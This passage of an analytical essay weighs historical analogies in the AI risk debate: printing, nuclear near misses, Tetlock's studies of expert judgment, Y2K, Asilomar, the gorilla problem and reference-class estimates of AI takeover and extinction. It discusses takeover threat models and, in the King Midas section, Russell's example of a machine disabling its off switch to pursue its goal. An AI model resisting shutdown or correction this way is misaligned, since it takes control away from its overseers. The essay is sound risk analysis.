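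These cities had no significant advantage in the century before 1500, which is evidence against the possibility that printers simply picked places that were about to grow. Dittmar also used distance from Mainz to isolate the effect of printing. Casting metal type was a trade secret that Gutenberg's associates and their apprentices carried outward from Mainz, so nearby cities were more likely to get a press early, for reasons that had little to do with their prospects. This method gave a larger estimate. He thinks much of the benefit came through trade, because printers sold hundreds of different manuals that taught merchants arithmetic, bookkeeping and the calculation of interest. Ports with presses gained the most. Among cities without ports, the advantage was small and not statistically significant.

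The same presses printed Martin Luther's pamphlets, and many historians doubt that the Reformation could have spread without printing. The religious wars that followed included the Thirty Years' War of 1618 to 1648, which killed millions and emptied some flourishing German cities. The witch-hunting manual *Malleus Maleficarum* first appeared in the 1480s. European courts went on to execute roughly 40,000 to 50,000 people for witchcraft, but the worst trials came about a century after the manual's first printing, so it can't be the whole explanation.

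Dittmar's figures show how much the time horizon matters. In a simple comparison, cities with early presses outgrew the others by 20 percentage points between 1500 and 1600, but by only 7 points between 1500 and 1800. In Germany, cities with early presses grew less than the others over the three centuries. But when he adjusts for other influences on growth, such as a city's initial size and whether it was a port or a capital, he estimates that an early press made a city about 21 percent larger by 1600 than it would otherwise have been, and about 35 percent larger by 1800.

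Dittmar warns against treating the wars purely as outside shocks to cities with presses, because print helped to spread the Reformation. He suggests that the damage from the wars may have offset some of the economic gains. Leaving out the war years to get a cleaner estimate of the benefits therefore also leaves out some of the harm.

City growth is also a poor measure of how people fared. More people died in these cities than were born there, so they grew by attracting migrants, and a thriving city may have drawn some of its residents from another city. The figures don't count villagers who died in the wars. Looking at a longer period adds later people who benefited, but it doesn't help the people who were harmed. The higher wages of the late nineteenth century didn't help a hand-loom weaver ruined in the 1820s. An optimist who says that printing worked out well is adding up gains and losses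 across different lives, and a pessimist can refuse to do that without disputing the history.

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) makes this choice without discussing it. It argues that history contains no true singularity, meaning a break so sharp that existing laws and institutions stop working, and that societies eventually absorbed every past disruption. Its examples include the printing press, the Black Death and the Columbian Exchange, the transfer of crops, animals and diseases across the Atlantic after 1492. But the Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people, and disease and conquest killed most of the Indigenous population of the Americas. European states absorbed these shocks, but the Aztec and Inca states did not survive. If such events count as governable, then a governable AI transition could still kill most of the people alive when it begins.

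### Nuclear weapons and near misses

The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since. But people came close several times. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in October 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. According to one crew member's later account, the captain wanted to fire it, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, helped talk him out of it. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles in flight. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly told his superiors it was a false alarm, though he was partly guessing.

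An optimist can say that the system included people like Arkhipov and Petrov, that leaders had every reason to hold back, and that deterrence passed several hard tests, while a pessimist can reply that someone else might have been on duty. The two may agree on how many close calls there were and still disagree about how likely each one was to end in nuclear war.

Suppose there were ten independent close calls. If each had a 1 in 100 chance of leading to war, the chance of getting through all ten was 0.99^10, or about 90 percent. If each had a 1 in 10 chance, it was 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. The peaceful outcome is about 2.6 times as likely if the system was robust enough to keep the risk at 1 in 100, so it is some evidence of robustness, but not strong evidence. Someone who started out 80 percent sure that the risk was 1 in 10 each time should still be about 61 percent sure. Learning of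 an eleventh close call wouldn't settle the matter either, because it would mean both that there had been more chances of war than people knew and that one more had passed safely.

A near miss that gets past every safeguard but one should worry people more than one stopped by the first of five. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and released two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer who later reviewed the accident concluded that one simple switch had prevented a catastrophe. That is evidence of danger, whatever one thinks of deterrence. Petrov's case is less clear. If he had reported an attack, his superiors would still have had to decide whether to believe it, and they might have waited for radar to confirm the missiles.

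People in the AI debate use the nuclear record both to reassure and to alarm. Some optimists on the Lex Fridman podcast took humanity's past escapes as a sign of resilience, while some pessimists thought the lack of a catastrophe had bred complacency. Makrehchi uses nuclear weapons both ways in a single paper, as the model for AI's irreversible risks and as one of the disruptions that societies learned to govern, since ordinary life continued under deterrence and treaties. These claims are compatible, because daily life can go on normally for decades under a small yearly risk of disaster.

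People who worry about AI sometimes rely on the reassuring reading. Hatz describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues in which states would threaten to attack the infrastructure their rivals need for superintelligence, to deter them from seizing a lead. The proposal adapts the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, so it appeals only to people who think deterrence worked for reasons other than luck.

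The writers Hatz reviews also disagree about nuclear secrecy. Before the bomb existed, the physicist Leó Szilárd urged colleagues to keep fission research secret. Katja Grace found that he had limited or ambiguous success, though he probably made physicists more aware of how others might use their work. Toby Ord is more skeptical of secrecy, because Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its security. He concludes that AI developers can't postpone safety work until just before they build a powerful system, since rivals would be close behind them. Zaidi and Dafoe add that secrecy can harm an organization's own decisions and undermine the trust that cooperation needs. Although these writers all take the dangers of AI seriously, they disagree, partly because nobody knows how quickly the bomb would have spread if physicists had published everything.

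### How experts judge close calls

In work published between 1998 and 2001, the psychologist Philip Tetlock studied how experts answer such questions by surveying historians and specialists in world politics. He measured how committed they were to general theories of history, including the theory that when a state threatens to become too powerful, other states unite against it. If that is a law of world politics, Hitler was bound to lose. Tetlock then presented "what if" statements that challenged the theories, such as the claim that Germany would have won the Battle of Britain if Göring had kept attacking British airfields and radar stations.

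For each statement, the experts rated whether the initial change could have happened, whether it would have had the stated effect, and whether that effect would have altered history much. Experts committed to a theory were more resistant than less committed experts, on all three grounds, to statements that threatened it. They most often objected that the change wouldn't have mattered much in the end, because other forces would have brought history back to roughly the same course. They were least likely to deny that the initial change was possible.

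So prior theory did predict which close calls an expert accepted, but that doesn't prove bias. An expert may believe in the balance of power because, after years of study, the alternatives look implausible. Another result is harder to defend in this way. Tetlock measured the experts' need for closure, which is a preference for simple, definite answers. The experts rated their agreement with eight statements, such as "I dislike questions that can be answered in many different ways", and wrote briefly on whether the twentieth century had to be so violent. Those with a greater need for closure were more resistant to historical claims that threatened their theories, though liking definite answers has no obvious bearing on whether Germany could have won the Battle of Britain. Still, Tetlock said his data didn't show which group was closer to the truth.

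In another experiment, he asked experts to imagine that researchers in newly opened archives had found evidence for or against a view of Soviet history. The experts were more critical of the research when its results contradicted their own views. This suggests that new evidence about a near miss won't necessarily lead two opposing camps to agree.

The experts accepted close calls much more readily when these helped them defend their own forecasts. Some had predicted in 1988 that the Soviet Communist Party would become more authoritarian over the next five years. When it didn't, they tended to point out that the hardliners' coup of 1991 had almost succeeded. Some who had expected white minority rule in South Africa to continue said that it would have, if not for two exceptional leaders, de Klerk and Mandela. Either defense could be correct. But people who accept near misses when these excuse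 a failed forecast, and reject them when they threaten a theory, will find support for their views in almost any history. In *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock recalls that neither liberals nor conservatives foresaw reforms as radical as Gorbachev's, yet nearly everyone felt that events had proved them right in some way.

Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow also varied how experts thought about the Cuban Missile Crisis. For each day of the crisis, the experts estimated how likely it then was to end peacefully or violently. Those who had first considered specific ways the crisis could have turned violent thought a violent ending remained possible until later in the crisis. The exercise had less effect on experts with a high need for closure. Because detailed scenarios seem more probable than they are, it also left some experts with probabilities that added up to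 more than 100 percent. Optimists will probably be too confident if they never imagine how 1962 could have gone wrong, though pessimists who collect such scenarios can easily overcorrect.

A contributor to Econlib (2015) objects that Tetlock's work shows overconfidence only on questions that experts dispute, because he deliberately left out the easy ones. For instance, if the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand had failed in 1914, Europe would very likely have stayed at peace for at least a few more years, because incidents shocking enough to start a major war are rare. The objection is fair, but it doesn't weaken the findings much for AI, because the close calls people cite in that debate are mostly disputed.

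*Predicting the Past* (Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests holding experts to account by having historians write down, before closed archives open, what they expect the archives to contain, how confident they are and why. Britain's National Archives withholds many government documents for twenty years, so historians often know that a file exists without knowing its contents. Gill and colleagues, who include Tetlock, also propose tournaments in which participants try to predict the contents of newly released documents that the organizers have already seen. Historians with rival interpretations could agree beforehand on which discoveries would favor which side.

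Some past claims would have failed this kind of test. At least one historian concluded that the friendship between Churchill and Roosevelt had effectively settled the question of Britain's First World War debts by 1940. Archives on both sides of the Atlantic now show that the debts caused diplomatic friction for decades. Two historians who disagree about the false alarm of 1983 could predict what Soviet files would show about the checks that remained after Petrov. The files couldn't show what his commanders would have done if he had reported an attack, so some of the disagreement would probably remain.

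### The Year 2000 bug and the countries that did little

Many computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they were liable to treat 2000 as 1900. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* puts the worldwide cost of preparing for the bug at around $300 billion. When the date came, there were only minor problems. The economist Quiggin writes in *Y2K* that everyone then claimed victory. People who had dismissed the danger said they had been right, supporters of the repairs took credit for fixing the bug, and a few believers in total collapse suspected a cover-up.

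A short calculation with invented percentages shows why the quiet New Year couldn't settle the argument. Suppose someone gives equal odds to three possibilities and then learns that almost nothing went wrong.

| Possibility | Belief before | Chance of a quiet New Year | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bug was never dangerous | 33% | 99% | 51% |
| It was dangerous and the repairs worked | 33% | 90% | 46% |
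| It was dangerous and the repairs failed | 33% | 5% | 3% |

Each figure in the last column is the starting belief multiplied by the chance of a quiet New Year, scaled so that the column adds up to 100 percent. The quiet New Year nearly rules out the possibility that the repairs failed. It barely separates the other two views, because it is only 1.1 times as probable under one as under the other (a likelihood ratio of 99 ÷ 90). More reports of the same quiet New Year wouldn't change this. To tell the two views apart, people need an observation that is much more probable under one than the other, and the obvious place to look is somewhere that didn't make the repairs.

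The Year 2000 bug allows an unusually good test, because people had predicted what would happen in countries thought to be less prepared. Quiggin writes that the dominant view in 1999 was that most large organizations in the English-speaking world had fixed the problem in time, but that the results elsewhere would be dire. Governments warned people not to travel to countries such as Italy and Russia, and withdrew non-essential embassy staff. Those countries then came through about as smoothly as the United States and Britain. A news report reposted by the Cult Education Institute, *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse*, quotes Maggie Parent of Morgan Stanley Dean Witter, who had expected "some significant blowouts" and said the question of why the damage wasn't worse was "plaguing all of us".

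The Irish Times' skeptical *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise* cites Russia, China and small African countries as evidence that the scare may have been, at least in part, a huge con. If a country that made no repairs had a 99 percent chance of a quiet New Year when the bug was harmless, and a 20 percent chance when it was dangerous, a quiet New Year there would favor the harmless view by about five to one. Those numbers are also invented, but a ratio of five is far more informative than the 1.1 from countries that made the repairs.

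Defenders of the repairs had two replies. CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) argues that developing countries, Russia and eastern Europe depended much less on technology and were more used to coping when things broke. Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* questions whether Italy really did so little. The Italian government had supposedly spent only £1.6 million, against about £20 billion for the whole UK, but according to the research firm GartnerGroup, the Italian figure covered only the running costs of a coordinating body.

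Countries could also benefit from foreign repairs that they hadn't paid for. Firms in China, for example, used a lot of imported hardware and software and expected the foreign suppliers to fix it. All of this makes the low-spending countries a less clean comparison. If a dangerous bug would have left them a 60 percent chance of a quiet New Year, rather than 20 percent, the likelihood ratio falls from about five to less than two.

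Even so, the people who warned of disaster in Italy and Russia knew that those countries were less prepared, and presumably had some idea of how much the countries relied on computers. Their prediction failed, and some of the explanations for the failure came afterward, much like the defenses Tetlock collected. Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, concludes that most of the worldwide spending was, in retrospect, unproductive or at least misdirected. That seems a better reading than calling Y2K either a hoax or a triumph. On this reading, some systems needed urgent repair, but organizations also spent a great deal on others they could have fixed after they failed.

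Comparing similar firms in the same country would give better evidence than comparing Britain with Russia, if some of the firms repaired everything and others waited to see what broke. Programmers could also take an unrepaired copy of a system, set its clock forward and watch what failed. That comes close to showing what would have happened without the repairs.

The view that the repairs worked is more hopeful for AI than it may seem, because it implies that the danger was real but also that people heeded a warning, paid for the work and finished on time. A pessimist who cites the episode this way is arguing that precautions work. The episode differs from AI risk in that programmers knew what the fault was, how to correct it and exactly when they had to finish.

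### Recombinant DNA after Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumor virus could escape from a laboratory and spread cancer. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to suspend the most worrying experiments. About 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume. They recommended stricter containment for riskier experiments and the use of weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed rules the following year.

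Nobody has traced an epidemic to recombinant DNA research. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, signed the 1974 appeal to pause some of these experiments but later thought the alarm had been a mistake. Others regard the 1975 Asilomar conference as the model of how scientists should handle a new danger. Fifty years without an epidemic is consistent with both views, because the danger may have been small or the precautions may have worked. The lack of major computer failures at the start of 2000 is ambiguous for the same reason.

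The results of relaxing the rules are more informative. The NIH began to do so within a few years, and work that had once required special facilities became routine in thousands of laboratories. If the danger had been large and only the strict rules had contained it, accidents should have followed. But officials relaxed the rules first where they had reason to think the risk was low, and laboratories still handle dangerous microbes under tight containment. The absence of accidents is therefore good evidence that most of the restricted work was safe, but much weaker evidence about the most dangerous possible experiments.

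Researchers also tested the feared outcome directly. A team at the NIH that included Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin put DNA from polyoma, a virus that can cause tumors in rodents, into the gut bacterium. They then exposed mice to the bacteria in a laboratory with the highest level of containment. They reported in 1979 that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. The debate over the Year 2000 bug mostly lacked this kind of evidence, in which researchers deliberately create the hazard instead of inferring its size from the absence of accidents. The experiment covered only one virus in one weakened strain, so it doesn't show that every such experiment would have been harmless.

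Rowe and Martin's experiment doesn't show that the pause was a mistake. Nobody had done the experiment in 1975, and a delay of a few months was minor compared with what some biologists feared. A precaution can be reasonable even if it turns out to have been unnecessary, as with insurance on a house that never burns down. An optimist who cites Asilomar as a false alarm and a pessimist who cites it as sensible caution could both be right, because the optimist is describing the size of the danger and the pessimist is judging a decision made before anyone knew it. To use the episode as evidence that AI is safe, the optimist would need a result like Rowe and Martin's for AI systems.

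## What does a single precedent prove, and what does a long record prove?

Even people who read a historical episode in the same way can disagree about how much it proves. Pessimists about AI tend to argue from a single case. Humans took control of the planet from every other animal, they say, so a more capable newcomer can take control. Optimists tend to argue from a long record. They point out that people have feared many technologies and none has ended humanity, and conclude that AI probably won't either. These arguments are compatible, so repeating the evidence for one doesn't refute the other. In the same way, a single winner proves that lottery tickets can win, even though a count of all the tickets would show that they nearly always lose.

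One winning lottery ticket proves that winning is possible, but finding the base rate requires counting the losing tickets too. Counting is much harder for AI, because people disagree about which historical cases to include.

### The gorilla problem, premise by premise

Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, defines the gorilla problem as the question of whether people can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that contains much more intelligent machines. He doesn't number his premises, but the argument seems to need these:

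1. Humans control what happens to gorillas.
2. They have this control because they are more intelligent.
3. People may build machines that are much more intelligent than people.
4. Greater intelligence would give those machines control over people, as it gave humans control over gorillas.
5. So people may end up with no future beyond what the machines allow.

Hardly anyone disputes premise 1. Critics such as Vinding dispute premise 2, because humans may owe their position to accumulated culture. Carlsmith (2022) partly concedes this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, noting that a single human without help or education would plausibly fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Pessimists can answer this objection by broadening the premise. Grace and Young (2024), in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, credit human dominance to "cognitive and coordination abilities",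 which could include abilities that come from culture. But the broader the premise is, the more abilities AI needs before the argument applies to it.

Premise 3 is a forecast about AI, and the gorilla precedent gives no evidence about it. Premise 4 extends the argument from animals to machines, and the disanalogy about design matters here because people can shape the systems they build. Grace and Young also list an objection from human history. Powerful countries arguably control weaker ones without wiping them out, and most colonized countries eventually gained independence. This is a stronger objection to predictions of extinction than to predictions of loss of control, because the colonies did lose control, often for generations. It is also only partly reassuring about extinction, given how many Indigenous Americans died after Europeans arrived.

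The word "may" in the conclusion matters. Grace and Young's version of the argument concludes that AI *will* dominate humans, which requires a much stronger premise about what greater ability leads to. Russell treats a takeover as a logical possibility that makes people uneasy. He says that if we knew nothing more, the only plausible response would be to try to ban human-level general-purpose AI. He dislikes that option and doubts it would work, so he looks for the reason better AI might be dangerous.

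He calls his answer the King Midas problem. Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then could not eat. Similarly, people may give a machine an objective that leaves out something they care about, and a very capable machine will pursue it anyway. It will also have a reason to resist correction. For example, a machine whose only objective is to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't fetch the coffee if someone switches it off.

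This second argument doesn't depend on the gorilla comparison. In *AI Regulation*, his opening statement at a US Senate hearing, Russell (2023) asked how people can keep power "forever" over entities more powerful than themselves, and explained the danger through badly specified objectives, without mentioning gorillas. The gorilla problem is a reason to take the question seriously, but Russell's estimate of the danger has to depend on whether the Midas problem is real and whether engineers can solve it.

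### From possible to likely, and from rare to impossible

Pessimists go wrong when they move from "this can happen" to "this will probably happen" without further evidence. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* pairs thirteen ways that artificial superintelligence could go wrong with historical precedents for each, which is a good answer to anyone who dismisses the dangers as pure fantasy. But it also says that when a much smarter and better organized agent enters a domain, it "typically" rebuilds the environment for its own ends. That is a claim about frequency, and a search for precedents of disaster can't support it on its own, because it passes over the newcomers that died out or settled in without much effect.

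Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* challenges a similar step, the idea that more intelligent species "naturally" drive less intelligent ones extinct. A single case can't support "naturally" or "typically". It shows that something has happened at least once, but to know how often it happens, we also need to know how many times it could have happened.

Optimists make the matching error when they infer "this can't happen" from "this has never happened". Every new kind of disaster has a clean record until it occurs. Before Hiroshima, no single bomb had ever destroyed a city. A clean record is also quite likely when the risk is small but real. If some danger has a 1 percent chance of ending humanity in each decade, people have about a 95 percent chance of surviving the first 50 years and may well conclude that it is harmless. Over 1,000 years, the same danger has a 63 percent chance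 of killing everyone, which is why Russell's word "forever" makes his question so demanding.

An optimist can weaken a possibility proof by showing that the precedent isn't a case of the thing in question, but not by pointing to all the times it didn't happen. A pessimist can weaken a base rate by showing that the past cases are too few or too unlike AI, but not by pointing to one frightening exception from another class.

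### No extinctions in seven technologies, or in eighty

A record without disasters lowers the probability that a reasonable person should give to disaster, and the size of the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose people have feared that each of n technologies might cause human extinction, and none did. To estimate the chance that the next one will, a statistician needs a prior, which is what they believed before looking at the record.

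A common choice for someone with little evidence is to describe the unknown rate at which feared technologies cause extinction with the Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, also called the Jeffreys prior. It gives low and high rates equal weight, so the starting estimate is 50 percent. Rates near 0 and 1 get more weight than rates in the middle, which fits the idea that such technologies may cause extinction almost never or almost always. In later estimates, the prior counts as half an extinction and half a survival already observed.

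After n technologies and k extinctions, the estimated probability that the next technology causes extinction is (k + 0.5) ÷ (n + 1). Since k is zero, this is 0.5 ÷ (n + 1).

| Feared technologies, with no extinctions (n) | Estimate for the next one | Extinction rate that would give humanity only a 1% chance of such a record |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6.25% | 48% |
| 9 | 5.0% | 40% |
| 20 | 2.4% | 21% |
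| 80 | 0.62% | 5.6% |

The estimate for 7 technologies is ten times the estimate for 80, although neither record contains an extinction. The last column, calculated as 1 − 0.01^(1/n), shows how little a short record rules out. Even if nearly half of all feared technologies caused extinction, humanity would have had a 1 percent chance of surviving seven of them.

The counts of 7 and 80 match figures from *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023). Freitas-Groff picked out every invention in Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions for which he could construct a story about how it might risk something like extinction. His estimates imply that he found about 80, which he grouped into about nine fairly distinct categories. He also worked out what share of today's emerging technologies come with plausible claims of extinction risk and applied that share to the past, which gave about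 seven.

No rule determines how many past inventions to count. The blog post *On AI Doom* suggests a short list, because scientifically serious fears of human extinction seem to have begun with nuclear weapons. An optimist who wants a longer list has to add inventions that few experts feared at the time or count similar inventions separately. But similar inventions, such as successive models of the same missile, are not independent tests of whether technology is safe.

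The prior also matters, because the record contains no extinctions to outweigh it. If the statistician instead treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely at the start, the estimate becomes 1 ÷ (n + 2), or 11 percent for 7 technologies and 1.2 percent for 80. Both priors seem too pessimistic. Someone who held the Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior before the first of seven feared technologies would have given humanity only a 21 percent chance of surviving them all, and about a 6 percent chance of surviving 80. Freitas-Groff thinks these estimates of the risk should perhaps be treated as upper bounds, since they ignore other evidence, such as humanity's survival for hundreds of thousands of years.

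The absence of human extinction from the historical record is also less reassuring than it looks. The record would contain no extinction however dangerous past technologies were, because nobody would have survived to write it down. Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this. Counts of smaller disasters are much less affected, because survivors can record them, but researchers must then decide how to extrapolate from small disasters to extinction.

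### Counting false alarms

Optimists who cite moral panics often have a different record in mind. They count how often alarmed people were wrong, whether or not anyone had predicted extinction.

The precautionary principle favors acting against a possible harm before the evidence is conclusive. Its critics argue that it will lead governments to regulate many risks that are minor or don't exist. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) tested this claim in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. They reviewed the literature on science policy and interviewed authorities on regulation, looking for cases that somebody had described as a false alarm. They found 88 and concluded that only four fit their definition of one.

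Hansen and colleagues examined 88 accusations that a warning was a false alarm, and four held up. Because they started from accusations rather than from all warnings, their result doesn't show that more than 95 percent of warnings come true. Their criteria may also have been too generous to the people who raised the alarm. For instance, they could treat the lack of a known safe level of exposure as a reason to call a risk real, even if nobody had demonstrated harm.

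In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner point out that most of the cases in the agency's reports on early warnings are the opposite of false alarms, since people gave early warnings and nobody took preventive action. But the agency was collecting lessons from failures, so its cases can't show how often warnings come true, and neither can Andreessen's list of panics. To measure that, somebody would have to list all the warnings from a given period without knowing how they turned out, and then check each one.

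These studies give good reason to doubt that warnings about new technology are nearly always mistaken. But they are a poor guide to the chance of extinction, because a warning can be correct about a much smaller harm. The people who feared asbestos were right, for example, but asbestos never threatened humanity's survival. It counts as both a true alarm and a technology humanity survived, so a pessimist who cites true alarms and an optimist who cites survivals may be describing the same technologies.

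### Freitas-Groff's numbers for rival classes

The count of inventions was part of Freitas-Groff's project to put numbers on several of the classes that people compare to superhuman AI. For each class, he looked for evidence on how likely human extinction is, what share of the resources available to humans AI would come to control, or both. He made separate estimates for the first ten years, the first fifty years and the whole lifetime of the technology, species or threat. He then averaged the estimates within and across classes, using weights he chose by judgment. He gave the most weight to the species class, followed by known extinction threats, and far less to the other classes because he found them much less informative.

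The table gives his weighted averages for the first fifty years.

| Reference class | Chance of extinction | Range of the estimates behind it | Share of resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly dominant species | 6.69% | 0 to 67% | 6.0% |
| Earlier inventions | 3.94% | 0.61% to 6.33% | 13.7% (chance of transforming the world) |
| Serious product defects | 2.29% | Nearly 0 to 58.5% | No estimate |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% | 0 to 0.10% | 30.5% |
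| Known extinction threats | 0.005% | 0 to 0.056% | No estimate |
| Governments and corporations | No estimate | No estimate | 20% |

The average for newly dominant species is more than 1,000 times the average for known extinction threats. Those threats include large asteroids, supernovae and biological attacks, and the highest figure among them comes from extrapolating bioterrorism death tolls. Freitas-Groff thinks these numbers are probably too low for AI, because an AI system with goals might deliberately hunt down survivors, which an asteroid can't do.

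The species figure adds the count of attempts that the gorilla problem lacks. About half of all megafauna species (large animals such as mammoths) went extinct around the time that humans arrived. If humans are the only relevant newcomer, this suggests a probability of 50 percent. But other apes are intelligent too, and Freitas-Groff knows of none that drove another species extinct. So he also divides the figure by 8, the number of great ape species, which gives 6.25 percent, and by 450, the number of primate species, which gives 0.11 percent. The 6.25 percent matches the estimate for seven technologies only by coincidence. He also includes animals that people brought to islands, where each introduced mammal predator raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points and introduced herbivores didn't raise it.

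The answer should be nearer 0.11 percent if chimpanzees and lemurs count as earlier attempts, and nearer 50 percent if they don't. Freitas-Groff quotes Carlsmith's observation that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled what happened to mice. This supports counting other species if the argument is about intelligence in general. A pessimist can reply that humans were the first to cross some threshold, perhaps language and culture, and that superhuman AI would start out beyond it. Counting only humans is then more appropriate, but it leaves the pessimist with only one case.

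Other human species might seem a closer match than mammoths, since they competed with modern humans for the same resources. Freitas-Groff estimates in the Effective Altruism Forum comments on *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* that modern humans may have caused the extinction of one out of roughly 18, the Neanderthals. This rate of about 6 percent is close to his average for the species class. He found the evidence too unclear to include in the report, since climate change is a plausible cause of most of these extinctions.

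He also had to decide how quickly AI would act, because humans took thousands of years to have their effect on the megafauna. He gave half the weight to the assumption that AI would act no faster than a biological species, which makes extinction within fifty years very unlikely. He gave the other half to the assumption that its speed depends on how much computation it performs, which would fit the whole process into those fifty years. Someone sure of either assumption should change the species estimate a lot.

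Freitas-Groff's estimates of the chance of extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combines and interprets the classes. The overall arithmetic mean is about 4 percent, while the geometric mean, which gives a few large numbers much less influence, is 0.03 percent. For example, the arithmetic mean of 10 percent and 0.001 percent is about 5 percent, but their geometric mean is 0.1 percent. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so he replaced zeros with the next smallest estimate.

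Freitas-Groff concludes that the risk is too large to dismiss as far-fetched, but that most of the classes don't support odds of extinction above 50 percent. The estimates for AI's share of resources are much higher, between 5 and 60 percent, with averages of about 16 to 26 percent. He says this is partly because technologies have transformed the world several times but have never caused human extinction. The gap comes from the inventions, from governments and corporations, and from forecasts of how much work AI could automate. In the animal cases, the two averages are about the same.

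That makes the higher figures less alarming than they appear. Tractors do most of the heavy work on modern farms without controlling the farms, and AI could likewise do a third of the work in an economy that people still run. Freitas-Groff agrees that his estimate allows for human autonomy, since people might decide what AI does with the resources. He thinks the chance of existential catastrophe, which includes extinction and permanent loss of control, should fall between his two sets of numbers.

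He calls the exercise rough and non-academic, and says that he was sometimes "a bit fast and loose" with his models. The estimate from AI systems so far rests on at most a few dozen fatal incidents, and none of the statistical distributions he tried fit the data. He treats the results as priors, or starting points, and the probabilities he actually believes are all higher.

The largest difficulty is choosing the weights. Suppose someone uses only two of the classes, newly dominant species and known extinction threats. Putting 90 percent of the weight on species gives a combined estimate of 6.0 percent, while putting 90 percent on known threats gives 0.7 percent. An optimist and a pessimist could accept every number in the table and still differ by a factor of about nine, because they would still have their original disagreement about whether AI is more like a species or an asteroid.

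### Reference class tennis

Philosophers identified this difficulty, known as the reference class problem, long before anyone applied it to AI. Suppose an insurer wants to know how likely a customer is to die within ten years. The customer is 60, smokes and runs marathons. The insurer can look up the death rate for people of 60, for smokers or for marathon runners, and will get a different answer each time.

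*The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek 2007) splits the reference class problem in two. The metaphysical problem is which of a person's different probabilities of death is the real one. Hájek thinks this question disappears once people accept that every probability is conditional, so that there is one probability of death given that someone smokes and another given that they run marathons, with no further fact about which is the true one. The epistemological problem is which probability to rely on, as an insurer must when setting a price. Hájek concedes that this problem remains.

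So for AI, "unlikely, given that AI is a technology" and "fairly likely, given that AI is a more capable newcomer" could both be true. An insurer would try to resolve such a conflict by using a narrower class, such as 60-year-old smokers who run marathons. That doesn't work for AI because no past technology has been an agent more capable than humans in general, so there is no record from which to calculate a frequency.

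When the two sides don't agree on a reference class, they tend to trade rival ones. Yudkowsky, in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, calls this "reference class tennis" and gives the example of three people arguing over whether AI would bring sudden and enormous change. One classed this idea with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which have supposedly never come true. The economist Robin Hanson classed it with sudden jumps in growth, such as the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and predicted a world economy that would double every week or two. Yudkowsky said that if he had to pick a class, he would choose the origin of life and the point at which human design began to replace evolution, and would expect a bigger break than either of the others did. *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013) describes such disputes ending with each player announcing, "I'm taking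 my reference class and going home." Whatever happens, someone will be able to say afterward that AI belonged in their class.

Yudkowsky's main complaint is about the "outside view", which means forecasting from the outcomes of similar cases and setting aside the details of the present one. He accepts that it works for some tasks. In one study, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, as they said they had with similar work in the past. Each essay resembles the next one as much as it resembles the earlier ones, and similar causes are at work every time. He compares this to drawing another ball from the same barrel.

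The invention of farming and the development of AI are not samples from the same population, so Yudkowsky thinks research about homework doesn't justify citing one reference class for AI and treating every further argument as an excuse. Used that way, the outside view ends the conversation. He prefers to reason about causes, even if this yields only weak and vague predictions. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, an earlier exchange with Hanson, Yudkowsky (2005) said that people tend to choose an analogy after deciding what the result ought to be. Holyoak and Simon's experiment suggests that this is partly right, since their students' analogies and verdicts seem to have developed together.

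Hanson replied in the comments on the later essay that he had spent more time than most people on Yudkowsky's arguments, and that expecting a kind of evidence to be weak is different from refusing to discuss it. He asked Yudkowsky to examine the track record of his own abstractions, such as "intelligence" and "self-improving". This seems fair, because people can pick a convenient mechanism as easily as a convenient reference class, and a causal story about AI has few past successes to support it.

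Freitas-Groff accepts that "the playing field for reference class tennis is large", but he still wants reference classes to start the conversation, much as good forecasters begin with a base rate and then adjust it. Some classes are more plausible than others, and comparing them shows what a person has to believe to reach a given number. Someone can get a chance of extinction above 50 percent from the record alone only by relying on what humans did to the megafauna. They can get one far below 1 percent in several ways, such as giving the animal cases little weight, counting every primate species as an earlier newcomer, or combining the estimates with a geometric mean.

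He also points out that many arguments about AI are about intelligence in general. For example, if instrumental convergence holds for intelligent agents, intelligent animals should also seek resources and try to preserve themselves, and biologists can check whether they do. Researchers can therefore use the record to test the pessimists' reasoning, even if nobody can agree on what frequency it shows.

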